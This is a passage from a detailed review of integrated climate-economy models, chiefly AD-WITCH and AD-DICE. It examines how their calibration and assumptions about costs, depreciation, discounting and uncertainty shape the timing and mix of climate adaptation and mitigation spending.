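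To get any adaptation in regions estimated to gain from climate change, the team assigned them damage instead. According to the 2012 revision, where the team's own estimate showed a gain, they used Nordhaus and Boyer's figure if it showed a loss. If both showed gains, as they did for the transition economies and for a region made up of South Korea, South Africa and Australia, the team chose a level of damage that would produce the reported adaptation spending. Nordhaus and Boyer had estimated a gain of 0.66% of output for the transition economies, while AD-WITCH has a loss of 0.80%. The change makes both mitigation and adaptation look more worthwhile there than the original estimates would.

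Bosello and colleagues describe the measurement of adaptation costs as "still at a pioneering stage" and say they tried to reproduce the ranking of regions by cost and effectiveness rather than the exact figures. The model's rankings match the published estimates reasonably well for effectiveness but only loosely for cost. Latin America has the second-lowest adaptation cost of the twelve regions in the published estimates but the fifth-highest in the model. Eastern Europe goes from joint fourth-highest to third-lowest.

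Many of the model's inputs were guesses or single values applied to very different places. The cost table in the 2012 revision lists early warning systems at $5 million in every region, from the United States to sub-Saharan Africa. In the model, adaptation prevents 40% of the damage to settlements everywhere. The team fitted the model only at 2.5°C, so the amount of adaptation worth doing at 1°C or 1.5°C depends on the form of the equations, as it does in AD-DICE.

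The fit also doesn't test how spending is divided between defences and reactive measures. The published comparisons between model and data cover total cost, total damage and the share of damage avoided, and the model could match all three with very different divisions. The regional figures in the cost table add up to about $559 billion a year at 2.5°C. About 94% of that is for measures the team classes as defensive capital, mostly irrigation, other water supply and the protection of buildings and infrastructure. Cooling and medical treatment make up 5%, and research 1%. The table has no column for changes in farming practice, which the team lists as a reactive measure, so the reactive share is probably too low. In South Asia, reactive measures account for about $1 billion out of $56 billion. In the model's results, however, reactive measures make up 57% of developing countries' adaptation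 spending over the century.

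## The 2010 result: mitigation first, adaptation later

Bosello and colleagues ran AD-WITCH with two levels of damage and two pure rates of time preference, which gave four scenarios. They fitted the low damage level to published estimates, and the high level is about twice as large. Both rates, 3% and 0.1%, decline over time. They compared the single planner's choices in each scenario with a no-policy case, in which regions neither cut emissions nor adapt.

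### The reference path

The reference scenario combines low damage with the 3% rate. Carraro and colleagues, who are the same three economists, published more detailed figures from these runs in 2009. The amounts are per year, in 2005 dollars:

| | 2035 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts, compared with no policy | 18.8% | 18.7% | 15.1% |
| Adaptation spending | $2 billion | $78 billion | $2,838 billion |
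| Damage avoided with mitigation only | $40 billion | $200 billion | $3,050 billion |
| Damage avoided with adaptation only | almost none | $100 billion | $7,920 billion |
| Damage avoided with both | $40 billion | $230 billion | $8,230 billion |

The planner starts cutting emissions at close to full strength and keeps the cuts between 15% and 19% throughout the century. Adaptation spending is very small in 2035, but it reaches $326 billion in 2060 and nearly $3 trillion in 2100. Warming still reaches 3°C to 3.4°C.

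Over the century, the planner spends $4 trillion on mitigation and $73 trillion on adaptation. The planner spends less than 1% of the adaptation money by 2050, so discounting greatly reduces its present value. At a discount rate of 3% a year, adaptation spending has a present value of $7–8 trillion, and mitigation spending about $2 trillion.

The benefits of mitigation and adaptation overlap. In 2100, mitigation alone would avoid about $3 trillion of damage and adaptation alone about $8 trillion, but the two together would avoid only $8.2 trillion. Once people are adapting on a large scale, cutting emissions prevents little further damage, but it reduces adaptation spending in 2100 by 12%.

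Bosello and colleagues call adaptation "by far the most effective damage-reducing strategy", but they find that it raises consumption less than mitigation does. Compared with no policy, mitigation alone raises discounted consumption over the century by 1.18%, adaptation alone by 0.49%, and the two together by 1.23%. They explain that adaptation takes up far more income, which leaves less to consume.

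These figures probably overstate the benefit of mitigation. Mitigation alone prevents damage worth about 1% of world output in 2100 and much less in earlier decades, yet in the same run, discounted output over the whole century is 0.98% higher than with no policy. Some of that gain must come from something other than avoided damage, and energy technology is a likely source. When regions act alone, they ignore how their research and experience with new technologies benefit others. The single planner counts those benefits, so its runs combine the gains from lower emissions with those from better-coordinated research.

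### Why mitigation starts first

The team gives two reasons for cutting emissions early. The climate responds slowly, as in Bosello's 2008 paper, and the energy system is slow to change, because power stations last a long time and research into new energy sources needs large investments years before it produces results. Adaptation takes at most one five-year period to start working, so the planner can leave it until damage is high, which in AD-WITCH is after 2030.

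The planner can wait because the lag is short, but that doesn't show that waiting is best. Without any policy, climate damage would already be $584 billion a year in 2035, yet the planner spends only $2 billion on adapting to it. It tolerates the rest because even the first unit of adaptation has a fixed dollar cost.

In the model, mitigation comes first only if regions cooperate. Carraro and colleagues also ran it with each region pursuing its own interest. Each region then pays the full cost of its emission cuts but shares the benefits with the rest of the world, so emissions are almost the same as with no policy. Regions still adapt, because the benefits of a sea wall stay mostly within the region that builds it, and their combined spending on adaptation reaches $3.2 trillion in 2100.

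With cooperation, the planner's emissions are nearly the same until 2030 whether or not adaptation is available. With adaptation, they are 10% higher by 2055 and 30% higher by 2100. In *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, Bosello and colleagues again find early mitigation followed by large adaptation spending a few decades later. They argue that being able to adapt makes climate policy cheaper but does not justify postponing mitigation. But that paper considers a target for stabilising greenhouse gases, and a binding target would require early cuts no matter how cheap adaptation was.

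The team concludes from the 2010 results that climate funds should favour mitigation in the short run. Funders were already doing so. Bosello and colleagues' 2012 revision cites an estimate that $93 billion of $97 billion in climate funding went to mitigation and $4.4 billion to adaptation. But $4.4 billion is more than twice what the planner in the reference scenario spends on adaptation worldwide in 2035. The reference path is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone should spend in a given year.

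### Defensive capital before reactive spending

Although adaptation as a whole starts late, the planner pays for defensive capital before reactive measures. Defensive capital makes up 99% of the small amount spent on adaptation in 2035, 83% of spending in 2050 and 44% in 2100. Reactive spending overtakes it only after 2085. Bosello and colleagues conclude that stocks, "either of knowledge or of defensive capital, need to be anticipated".

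The mix differs between members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest of the world. These are the figures for the reference scenario:

| | Outside the OECD, 2010–2050 | Outside the OECD, 2055–2100 | OECD, 2010–2050 | OECD, 2055–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total adaptation spending | $0.69 trillion | $58.3 trillion | $0.01 trillion | $14.1 trillion |
| Defensive capital | 85% | 42% | 97% | 88% |
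| Reactive spending | 15% | 58% | 2% | 10% |
| Research | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 2% |

The OECD's 97% is a share of a small total, about $10 billion ($0.01 trillion) over four decades. The planner there spends a negligible amount on adaptation in 2035 and $2 billion in 2050.

Over the whole century, defensive capital makes up 43% of developing countries' adaptation spending. (The paper's text gives 49%, but the dollar amounts in its table match the lower figure.)

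Capital comes first largely because of the low elasticity and the build lag, whatever the data on damage.

Comparing yearly spending also makes capital look more important at the start than it is later. Suppose a region wants $100 of defensive capital, a tenth of which wears out each year, and $10 a year of reactive measures. In the first year it spends $100 on capital and nothing on reactive measures, because the capital isn't working yet. After that, it spends $10 a year on replacing worn-out capital and $10 on reactive measures. Capital's share of spending falls from 100% to 50%, although the region's planned mix of protection never changes. The planner in AD-WITCH keeps adding to its defences, so this effect probably explains only part of the shift towards reactive spending.

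Bosello and colleagues explain the regional difference partly by the type of damage. In rich countries, more of the damage is to coasts and infrastructure, which people have to protect in advance. In poor countries, more of it is to farming, health and energy use, where reactive measures work better. They also argue that rich countries can more easily give up consumption now for protection later, while poor countries have to act "in emergency".

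The second explanation fits the results badly. Developing countries spend 85% of their adaptation money on defensive capital before 2050, when they are poorest, and spend more on reactive measures than on capital only after they have grown richer. The planner also has perfect foresight, so it never faces an emergency. The types of damage in each region are the more likely cause, and they affect the results through the weights the team chose for capital and reactive adaptation.

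Carraro and colleagues removed one kind of adaptation at a time to test how much each matters. With all three available, a dollar of adaptation prevents $1.73 of damage, in discounted terms. Without reactive adaptation it prevents $1.02, and without defensive capital $1.30. They conclude that a government limited to one kind should choose reactive adaptation, except in OECD countries, which should choose defensive capital.

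This is weak support for putting reactive measures first. The return per dollar doesn't measure the total damage a programme prevents. The published equations also give no protection when either kind of adaptation is missing, so the runs must have departed from them.

Developing countries spend $59 trillion on adaptation over the century, about four times as much as the OECD. Their yearly spending passes $500 billion in 2065 and $2 trillion by the end of the century. For every region to spend the same share of its income on adaptation, OECD countries would have to transfer an average of $470 billion a year to other regions, compared with about $100 billion in official development aid in 2007. The transfers would be fairly small until 2030 and rise sharply afterwards.

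### Why research gets so little

Adaptation research receives about 0.5% of all adaptation spending, and more than 80% of that goes to research in rich countries. Bosello and colleagues explain that research is expensive, so the regions with a comparative advantage in it do most of it. But Carraro and colleagues give a simpler reason for both results in their 2009 report.

The team based research spending on a United Nations estimate for agriculture, scaled up to about $7 billion in 2060. They divided that total among regions according to how much each already spent on research of all kinds. The planner's research budget is small and concentrated in rich countries largely because of those inputs.

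The finding that removing research lowers the return on adaptation by less than 1% has the same weakness, because research in the model can improve only reactive measures. When Carraro and colleagues let research improve defensive capital as well, the planner invested much more in it.

The advice to build up knowledge early also has less support than the advice on defensive capital. Research rises from 0.2% of adaptation spending in 2035 to 0.5% in 2100. The need to develop a vaccine before an outbreak is a good reason to do research early, but these runs add little evidence for doing so.

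### Higher damage and lower discounting

The other three scenarios show how much the balance between mitigation and adaptation depends on damage and discounting. The first two columns give the share of damage each avoids over 2010–2100, and the last two give the share in 2050 alone:

| | Mitigation, 2010–2100 | Adaptation, 2010–2100 | Mitigation, 2050 | Adaptation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low damage, 3% rate | 10% | 34% | 11% | 3% |
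| Low damage, 0.1% rate | 40% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| High damage, 3% rate | 9% | 53% | 12% | 21% |
| High damage, 0.1% rate | 43% | 30% | 32% | 17% |

Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.1% raises mitigation's contribution over the century from 10% to 40%, because most of the damage that mitigation prevents lies far in the future. Doubling the damage at the 3% rate raises adaptation's contribution from 34% to 53% and barely changes mitigation's, because the additional damage in the second half of the century counts for little at that rate and adaptation is better at reducing damage that comes soon.

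The figures for 2050 are more informative about when to start adapting. At the low damage level, adaptation avoids 3% of that year's damage at either discount rate. A lower rate makes defensive capital cheaper to own but also leads the planner to cut emissions much more, and these two effects seem to cancel out in 2050.

Doubling the damage has a far larger effect, raising the share of damage that adaptation avoids in 2050 from 3% to 21%. One would expect such a jump when the planner has only just begun to adapt. A region that avoids 3% of its damage is just past the point where adapting becomes worthwhile, and by the square-root formula for the best amount of adaptation, it would avoid about 31% if its damage doubled. The model's worldwide figure is lower, but it averages over regions at different stages.

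High damage also raises early spending on defences. The world invests $0.6 trillion in defensive capital by 2050 in the reference scenario, and $9.4 trillion with high damage and a 0.1% discount rate. OECD countries account for most of the increase, going from about $10 billion to $5.5 trillion. Higher damage is probably the main cause, since discounting makes little difference to adaptation in 2050.

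When regions act separately with high damage and the 0.1% rate, adaptation spending is already $60 billion in 2020. In the cooperative reference scenario, it does not reach that level until the late 2040s. Doubling an uncertain damage estimate can therefore bring a large adaptation programme forward by decades.

Carraro and colleagues also used ICES, a model of trade between industries and regions, to estimate how much people would adjust to changing prices without any adaptation policy. If drought ruins a harvest in one country, for example, food prices rise and farmers elsewhere grow more. In the model, such adjustments reduced the worldwide loss in 2050 from about 1.55% of output to 1.1%.

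The team then used the remaining losses as the damage in AD-WITCH. The planner spent about $1.5 trillion on adaptation at the end of the century, half as much as before, and almost all of it in developing countries. Price adjustments explain only part of this drop, because the ICES estimates leave out extreme weather and catastrophes, which account for much of the original damage. ICES also assumes that workers and capital can move to new uses at no cost. Price adjustments therefore probably reduce the need for planned adaptation by less than half.

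### What the late start depends on

The damage function, whose shape comes from Nordhaus's work, gives small losses in the early decades. Carraro and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption delays adaptation. In an appendix, they refitted the model so that climate change already did some damage at the beginning of the century. Adaptation then started immediately and grew more smoothly.

They present this as evidence that their results are robust, since the planner still invests in defensive capital before reactive measures and developing countries still spend the most. But adaptation no longer started late, which was half of the 2010 headline result. The higher early damage may not be the only cause, because the team also changed the structure of adaptation in the same run, adding general and specialised adaptive capacity. The run also cannot show whether mitigation would still come first,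 because the regions acted separately and hardly cut emissions.

The late start also depends on the assumption that any defence can be working within five years. Bosello and colleagues argue that even slow coastal works take effect sooner than mitigation, which supports starting mitigation before adaptation but doesn't support starting long construction projects late. If a storm barrier takes 25 years to plan and build and a city needs it by 2050, work has to begin in 2025, whereas the planner in AD-WITCH could wait until 2045.

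Such a short lead time is safe under perfect foresight because the planner never builds too late. A real government might prepare for the low level of damage and then face the high one. None of the runs measures the cost of this mistake. In the model, that government could correct its plans and have new defences within five years, so even a run with surprises would understate the cost unless it also used a longer lag.

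Damage in AD-WITCH rises smoothly with temperature, and the model leaves out sudden changes in the climate system. This probably makes adaptation look more effective than it would be. The team fitted the model assuming that adaptation could prevent only 10% of catastrophic damage in most regions, and 0.1% in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America. In the equations, however, adaptation reduces catastrophic and other damage in a region by the same proportion. In the reference scenario, it avoids half of all damage worldwide by the end of the century, which is hard to reconcile with those assumptions.

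Bosello and colleagues do not recommend the modest emission cuts in their results. Even with high damage, the planner in their model limits warming to 2.5°C at best, above the European Union's target of 2°C. They argue that the risk of catastrophic and irreversible damage justifies larger cuts as a precaution, because adaptation does nothing to stop temperatures rising. In their view, governments should first set aggressive emission cuts on those grounds, without counting on adaptation, and then choose the adaptation that best deals with the remaining damage.

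The argument that mitigation can prevent catastrophes comes from outside the AD-WITCH model, which does not include them. It gives governments a reason to cut emissions early that does not depend on the model's damage estimates. When they should start adapting still depends on those estimates and on how long defences take to build.

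## 2010–2013: how far the timing depends on the model

The 2010 finding that adaptation starts late came from a single model. Members of the AD-DICE and AD-WITCH teams then worked with the OECD to compare the two models, first in a 2010 working paper and later in the 2011 article by Agrawala and colleagues. By then both models included stock and flow adaptation. AD-DICE has one planner for the whole world, while in these runs each AD-WITCH region acted in its own interest.

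In the main runs, nobody cuts emissions to limit climate damage. The AD-DICE planner starts adapting immediately, at a low level, while in AD-WITCH adaptation becomes visible only after about 2025. By 2100 the two models are close, with adaptation costing 0.8% of world output in AD-DICE and 0.6% in AD-WITCH.

The benefits of adaptation exceed its costs in both models. With both discounted at 3% a year over the century, adaptation costs 0.28% of output in AD-DICE and prevents damage worth 0.51%, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.80. In AD-WITCH it costs 0.19% and prevents 0.38%, a ratio of 2.03. Agrawala and colleagues treat both ratios as upper bounds, because emission cuts would leave less damage for adaptation to prevent. The ratios are averages over the whole century, so they don't show when adaptation starts, which is later in AD-WITCH despite its higher ratio.

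### The fixed-dollar explanation

Agrawala and colleagues attribute the different start dates to the models' different cost assumptions: the cost of protection rises with output in AD-DICE but is fixed in dollars in AD-WITCH. They fitted AD-WITCH to estimates for about 2065, when the world is much richer, so the same dollar cost is a much larger share of output in 2025.

Here is an example with invented numbers. World output is $75 trillion in 2025 and $200 trillion in 2065. Gross damage rises from 0.6% of output ($450 billion) to 2% ($4 trillion). In 2065, a programme that prevents 20% of the damage costs $400 billion, or 0.2% of output, in both models. The table shows what that programme, and one giving a fifth of the protection, would have cost and achieved in 2025:

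| | Damage prevented in 2025 | Cost if fixed in dollars | Cost if it rises with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | $90 billion | $400 billion | $150 billion |
| A fifth of the protection, at AD-WITCH's nearly constant unit price | $18 billion | $67 billion | $25 billion |
| A fifth of the protection, on the 2007 AD-DICE cost curve | $18 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion |

Fixing the cost in dollars makes adaptation 2.7 times as expensive in 2025, which is a reason to wait. But the whole programme loses money in 2025 under either pricing rule. An early start becomes worthwhile in the bottom row, where the first steps of protection cost almost nothing. With that cost curve, the planner would begin at once even if costs were fixed in dollars.

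The new AD-DICE probably still has a curve of this kind. Agrawala and colleagues' formula raises the combination of stock and flow to a power, and a power below 1 makes the first steps very cheap for what they achieve. De Cian and Ferranna list the power as 1 in all twelve AD-WITCH regions. The OECD comparison gives no value for AD-DICE, so this explanation is likely but not established.

Agrawala and colleagues also mention that the planner has reason to delay because adaptation in AD-WITCH works better as a region develops, so the same spending achieves more later.

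The comparison cannot separate these causes because the models differ in too many ways. Without adaptation, damage in 2100 is about 5% of output in AD-DICE and 4% in AD-WITCH. Defences wear out at 5% a year in one and 10% in the other. The elasticity between stock and flow is 2 in AD-DICE and 1.2 in AD-WITCH. A run of AD-WITCH with costs that rise with output would have tested the fixed-dollar explanation directly, but the paper reports no such run.

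### Which kind of adaptation gets the money

As in 2010, investment in stock starts before flow spending, and it does so in both models. The shares of adaptation spending are approximately:

| | AD-DICE, 2035 | AD-DICE, 2100 | AD-WITCH, 2035 | AD-WITCH, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 80% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Adaptive capacity | not included | not included | 45% | 15% |
| Flow (the remainder) | 20% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

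Adaptive capacity here means investment in things like weather services and research, which also lasts for years. Counting it together with stock adaptation makes the models' results much more similar. The combined share of spending on these long-lived measures falls from 80% to 60% in AD-DICE and from 90% to 60% in AD-WITCH.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams drew on much the same data and had to decide what counts as stock. In AD-DICE they divided each sector's spending between stock and flow, while in AD-WITCH they mostly assigned a whole sector to whichever kind was more common. Some of the assignments are unclear because the paper's text conflicts with a table in its appendix. The text treats changes in farming practice as flow in AD-WITCH, but the table lists farming as stock. The text also describes changes in leisure in AD-DICE as including only a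 little stock adaptation, while the table lists them as mostly stock.

A lower discount rate favours stock. When Agrawala and colleagues cut the pure rate of time preference from 3% to 0.1%, stock rose to about 82% of discounted adaptation spending in AD-DICE, an increase of almost 20%. For AD-WITCH they report a 10% increase, to about 55%, for stock and adaptive capacity combined. The 55% probably covers stock alone, because in the 2012 AD-WITCH results the two together already make up 65% at the higher rate.

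### Does faster wear favour stock?

Agrawala and colleagues remark that the faster wear rate in AD-WITCH leads to more emphasis on stock adaptation. At first sight this seems backwards, because faster wear makes defences more expensive to hold, which should lead the planner to hold less. With interest at 5%, holding $100 of defences costs $10 a year if they wear out at 5% a year, and $15 if they wear out at 10%.

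It does, but the planner also has to replace what it holds more often. Suppose a region only maintains its defences, without expanding them. Raising the wear rate from 5% to 10% has these effects, measured relative to flow adaptation:

| Elasticity between stock and flow | Amount of stock | Yearly spending on replacing stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, as in AD-WITCH | falls 39% | rises 23% |
| 2, as in AD-DICE | falls 56% | falls 11% |

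So the remark can be true of AD-WITCH's spending, but it is wrong about protection. Sea walls may take a larger share of the budget only because they are wearing out faster. Stock adaptation still gets a smaller share of spending in AD-WITCH than in AD-DICE, so other differences between the models must outweigh this effect. Agrawala and colleagues say their results held when they tried other wear rates.

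### When only one kind is available

A government may be unable to build in advance, or may lack the money to respond when damage comes. In slides on her 2011 work with AD-DICE, de Bruin concludes that when one kind of adaptation is restricted, more of the other can partly make up for it at low cost. She also finds that stock and flow adaptation are of similar size overall, though the balance varies widely between regions and types of damage.

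"Low cost" depends heavily on the elasticity of 2. With equal weights and equal yearly prices, the cheapest way to get a given amount of protection is to spend half the money on stock and half on flow. If one of them is unavailable, getting the same protection from the other multiplies the cost by:

2^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity. At 2, the cost doubles, in line with the statement by Agrawala and colleagues that spending would need to "almost double". At 1.5 it quadruples, and at AD-WITCH's 1.2 it rises 32-fold. At the 0.9 of the 2010 model, no amount of spending is enough. Nobody had measured the elasticity, so the models cannot settle whether a city that failed to build a wall could rely on emergency spending instead.

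Even a doubling would take only a small share of output, because adaptation costs about 0.3% of output in AD-DICE. The planner can also restore only part of the lost protection and either accept some extra damage or cut emissions further. In *How harmful are restrictions on adapting to climate change?* (2009), de Bruin and Rob Dellink found that leaving mitigation unchanged when adaptation is restricted may double the cost of the restrictions. A government that doubts its ability to adapt therefore has a reason to cut emissions more, and to do so early, because emission cuts take so long to work.

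### Adaptive capacity replaces research

Bosello and colleagues set out the revised AD-WITCH in full in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*. They removed the separate research branch and added adaptive capacity, which has two parts. Generic capacity represents a region's general level of development, including education and knowledge. It grows with productivity, and regions don't choose its level. Specific capacity is a stock that regions build by investing in early warning systems, climate forecasting, and new technology for adaptation. It depreciates at 3% a year, compared with 10% for defences.

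Three elasticities connect the parts:

| Inputs | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Stock and flow adaptation | 1.2 |
| Adaptation measures and adaptive capacity | 1.2 |
| Generic and specific capacity | 0.2 |

At an elasticity of 0.2, generic and specific capacity are needed in nearly fixed proportions. With equal weights, a region that starts with one unit of each and multiplies its specific capacity by ten raises its total capacity by only 19%. The low elasticity reflects the fact that an early warning system is of little use where people have no phones, roads or functioning local government. It also gives poor regions another reason to adapt later, when they are more developed.

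Research now belongs to specific capacity, so it can improve stock adaptation as well as flow.

The revision also raised the share of the budget that goes to knowledge and preparation. In the 2010 model, research made up about 0.5% of adaptation spending. In the revised model, with no emission cuts, specific capacity makes up 44% in 2030 and 16% in 2100. The increase comes from the calibration, not from a finding about the value of preparation. The team fitted the 2010 model to research spending of about $7 billion in 2060, and the revised model to $164 billion of spending on specific capacity in the same year. They had little data for the new category, so they set it at about 1% of world spending on education and research. Bosello and colleagues call this share "arbitrarily low" in the online appendix to the published article.

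The order of spending has a better basis. Specific capacity lasts longer than anything else in the model and raises the return on later measures, so it makes sense to build it early. Bosello and colleagues add that capacity is particularly important in developing countries, but it takes about a quarter of the discounted adaptation budget in both developing and OECD countries. Developing countries spend three times as much of their income on capacity as OECD countries do, but they also spend more on every other kind of adaptation.

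De Cian and Ferranna later tied generic capacity to income per head, using a study of how many people natural disasters affected in different countries during the 1990s. In their version, a 10% rise in income per head raises generic capacity by about 10%, and investment in education can raise both. The formula is flawed because the disaster study used population density, while the model uses a region's share of world population. Splitting a region into two identical halves would therefore raise each half's capacity by 18%, even though its people and institutions were the same.

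### Imposing a climate target

In the 2010 model, the planner weighs the cost of each emission cut against the damage it would prevent. *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, by Bosello and colleagues, instead requires the world to keep greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which would mean warming of about 2.5°C early in the next century. Regions trade emission permits to meet this target as cheaply as possible, and each decides for itself how much to adapt.

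These are the results in billions of 2005 dollars a year:

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No emission cuts** | | | |
| Adaptation spending | 8 | 250 | 2,331 |
| Residual damage | 562 | 1,705 | 6,376 |
| **With the target** | | | |
| Mitigation spending | 1,149 | 1,590 | 2,133 |
| Adaptation spending | 6 | 136 | 1,021 |
| Residual damage | 548 | 1,494 | 4,065 |

In 2030, the world spends almost 200 times as much on mitigation as on adaptation. Bosello and colleagues give the same reasons for this order as they did in 2010.

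Much of this gap follows from the target. Without it, mitigation spending is zero because each region leaves emission cuts to the others. The target forces regions to cut emissions whether or not the cuts are worth their cost. Mitigation, adaptation and residual damage together cost $65.4 trillion with the target, discounted at 3% a year to 2100, and $43.9 trillion without any emission cuts. A planner comparing only these totals would not have chosen this target. But the totals leave out everything after 2100 and any climate catastrophe, and Bosello and colleagues base their case for early mitigation partly on avoiding catastrophes.

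The planner in the 2010 runs began cutting emissions immediately even without a target, so an early start does not depend on having one, at least when countries cooperate. The target does affect the scale of discounted mitigation spending, which was about $2 trillion in the 2010 reference scenario and is $32 trillion here. Mitigation spending also stays above adaptation spending throughout the century, unlike in 2010.

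A target alone also does not determine when the money is spent. Agrawala and colleagues imposed the same 550 limit on both their models. In AD-WITCH, mitigation spending jumps to a peak early in the century because the target is strict and the energy system is slow to change. Spending rises gradually in AD-DICE, where the planner can pay for each cut in the decade when it happens. Agrawala and colleagues infer from this gradual path that adaptation would matter more in the early decades.

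### What emission cuts displace

*Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* finds that adapting makes emission cuts slightly more expensive, although its title suggests the opposite. Discounted mitigation spending is $29.6 trillion when nobody adapts and $32.3 trillion when they do, because an economy that suffers less damage would otherwise emit more and so has to cut more to meet the limit. Adaptation does lower the total cost including damage, but only by 0.4%, from $65.7 trillion to $65.4 trillion. Developing countries gain about 6%, while costs in OECD countries rise by 9%.

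Bosello and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their first version, released in 2011, that mitigation and adaptation are "complements rather than substitutes", while Agrawala and colleagues call them substitutes. The disagreement is mostly about words. Bosello and colleagues mean that the best policy in these models uses both. But doing more of one reduces the need for the other, which is the usual meaning of substitutes. For example, imposing the target halves discounted adaptation spending.

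Agrawala and colleagues found that mitigation displaces stock adaptation more than flow adaptation, especially in AD-DICE, and de Bruin reached the same conclusion. Stock adaptation competes more directly with mitigation because both involve paying now for later benefits. Suppose emission cuts begin now and reduce damage a little in 2050 and a lot in 2090. A city treating heat illness in 2050 has almost as many patients as it would have had without the cuts, so it spends almost as much. A city deciding in 2050 whether to build a wall has to consider damage up to 2090, and the cuts will prevent much of the damage that the wall would have prevented.

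In the revised AD-WITCH, the effect nearly disappears. The target reduces discounted spending on stock by 55%, on flow by 53% and on specific capacity by 46%. Stock and capacity, the long-lived measures, together make up about 65% of adaptation spending with or without the target. A likely reason is that most flow spending in AD-WITCH comes late in the century, when emission cuts have reduced damage most, while much of the investment in capacity comes early. Whether mitigation displaces a measure therefore depends on both how long the measure lasts and when people would have used it.

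### The size of damage again

Bosello and colleagues also ran the revised model with the same four combinations of damage and discounting as in 2010, without an emission target. Spending on stock, flow and specific capacity combined, in billions of dollars a year, was:

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low damage, 3% rate | 0.04 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Low damage, 0.1% rate | 0.3 | 2 | 29 |
| High damage, 3% rate | 4 | 15 | 97 |
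| High damage, 0.1% rate | 15 | 45 | 217 |

Doubling the damage estimate raises adaptation spending about twelvefold in 2030 but only roughly doubles it in 2100. The estimate therefore affects when adaptation begins far more than how large it eventually becomes.

Here, a lower discount rate more than triples adaptation spending in 2030, because regions act separately and hardly cut emissions. The rate had less influence in the 2010 results, where extra emission cuts seemed to offset its effect on adaptation.

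With high damage and a low discount rate, regions in the model spend $15 billion on adaptation in 2015. In the standard run, they do not reach that amount until after 2030. But the regions know from the start which level of damage they face.

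## 2009–2014: waiting, learning and catastrophe when damage is uncertain

In the models described so far, the planner knows from the first year how much damage there will be in 2080, but a real city does not. If it builds a barrier against damage that never comes, it cannot get the money back, which is a reason to wait for better information. But barriers take years to build, and a city that waits for clear evidence may flood while it is still building.

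### What waiting is worth

Suppose a city can build a flood barrier that costs 100 and takes five years to finish (all numbers are invented). Without a barrier, floods will cost 10 over the first twenty years and either 10 or 200, with equal chances, over the next twenty. The city will learn which at the start of the second period. A finished barrier stops all flood damage until year 40. Damage is spread evenly over each period, and there is no discounting.

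If the city starts now, it has no protection for the first five years. The barrier then prevents damage of 7.5 in the first period and an average of 105 in the second, so the city gains 12.5 on average compared with never building. If the city waits, it builds only if it learns that damage of 200 is coming. The barrier is then ready in year 25 and prevents 150 of the 200, for a gain of 50. This happens half the time, so the average gain from waiting is 25.

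As with the earlier sea wall, building now is better than never building but worse than waiting. If the modeller replaced the two possible losses with their average of 105, a planner with perfect foresight would wrongly build now, because a barrier started in year 20 would prevent only 79.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these average gains:

| | Build now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
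| Original example | 12.5 | 25 |
| Barrier takes 10 years to build, not 5 | 10 | 0 |
| High loss is 400, not 200 | 112.5 | 100 |
| City has learned nothing by year 20 | 12.5 | 0 |
| City can resell the barrier at full price if the loss turns out to be low | 57.5 | 25 |

If the barrier takes ten years to build, a city that waits gets it halfway through the bad period, when it can prevent only as much damage as it costs. Doubling the high loss also makes building first the better choice, because the city would lose 100 during construction instead of 50.

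The size of the loss matters only because of the lag. If the barrier worked as soon as the city paid for it, no loss would be large enough to make building first better. The city could wait until it saw the loss coming, whether 200 or 400, and prevent all of it. Waiting would give up 15 of protection on average and save 50, the cost of the barrier times the chance of not needing it.

Waiting also has no value if the city learns nothing in the meantime, and it loses most of its value if the city can undo its decision, as the resale row shows. Flow adaptation differs from stock adaptation because it is easy to undo. A city that hires pumps can stop hiring them, so it can decide whether they are worth the money this year without knowing what will happen in year 30.

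### Planners who learn

Felgenhauer and de Bruin (2009), in *The optimal paths of climate change mitigation and adaptation*, added learning to AD-DICE. Their planner decides in two periods and is at first unsure of the climate sensitivity, which is how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Before learning the sensitivity, the planner mitigates less and adapts less than one who knows from the start that it equals its average value.

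Adaptation in this model is a flow, so the planner can't be holding back to avoid wasting money on a wall. The result is therefore little help in deciding whether to delay long-lived defences. Felgenhauer and de Bruin also found that a wider range of possible climate sensitivities affects mitigation more than adaptation, which makes sense because sensitivity matters most in the long run.

Glanemann (2014), in *The Optimal Climate Policy of Mitigation and Adaptation*, modelled adaptation as a stock that the planner cannot sell, and calculated the value of waiting directly. She used real options analysis, which economists adapted from the pricing of financial options. Investing now gives up the option to invest later, so an investment has to return enough to cover both its cost and the value of that option.

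In Glanemann's model, the cost of climate damage drifts up and down at random, by about 7% in a typical year. Leaving aside the effect of rising carbon dioxide, the cost after twenty years has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 70% and 130% of today's level. The planner can add to defences at any time and in any amount, but mitigation is a single decision to commit to cutting emissions by 9%. For each level of carbon dioxide and existing defences, Glanemann works out how high the cost of damage must be before each measure is worth starting.

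She does this first without uncertainty, then with uncertainty but ignoring the option to wait, and finally including that option. Adding uncertainty alone hardly changes when adaptation starts, but including the option to wait raises the threshold for both measures considerably. The delay comes from uncertainty combined with unrecoverable spending, as in the flood barrier example.

The option to wait delays mitigation more than adaptation. Glanemann explains that mitigation requires a large commitment whose benefits are distant and uncertain, while the planner can build defences gradually and benefit from them soon. Part of this difference comes from her set-up, since a planner who could cut emissions in small steps would have less reason to wait.

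The best order for adapting and cutting emissions depends on how well protected the economy already is. The planner adapts first if the economy has few defences and cuts emissions first if it has many. In AD-WITCH, however, the planner starts with no defences and cuts emissions first.

Glanemann notes that her results fit the world's slow response to climate change. That fit is weak evidence that governments have good reasons to wait, because each of them also gains by leaving emission cuts to others. Her model may overstate the value of waiting where harm arrives suddenly, because its damage costs change in small steps and the planner usually has warning before they become high. Building quickly costs extra in the model, especially when damage is already high, but there is no fixed construction period during which a half-built defence gives no protection.

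### How the mix changes with the assumptions

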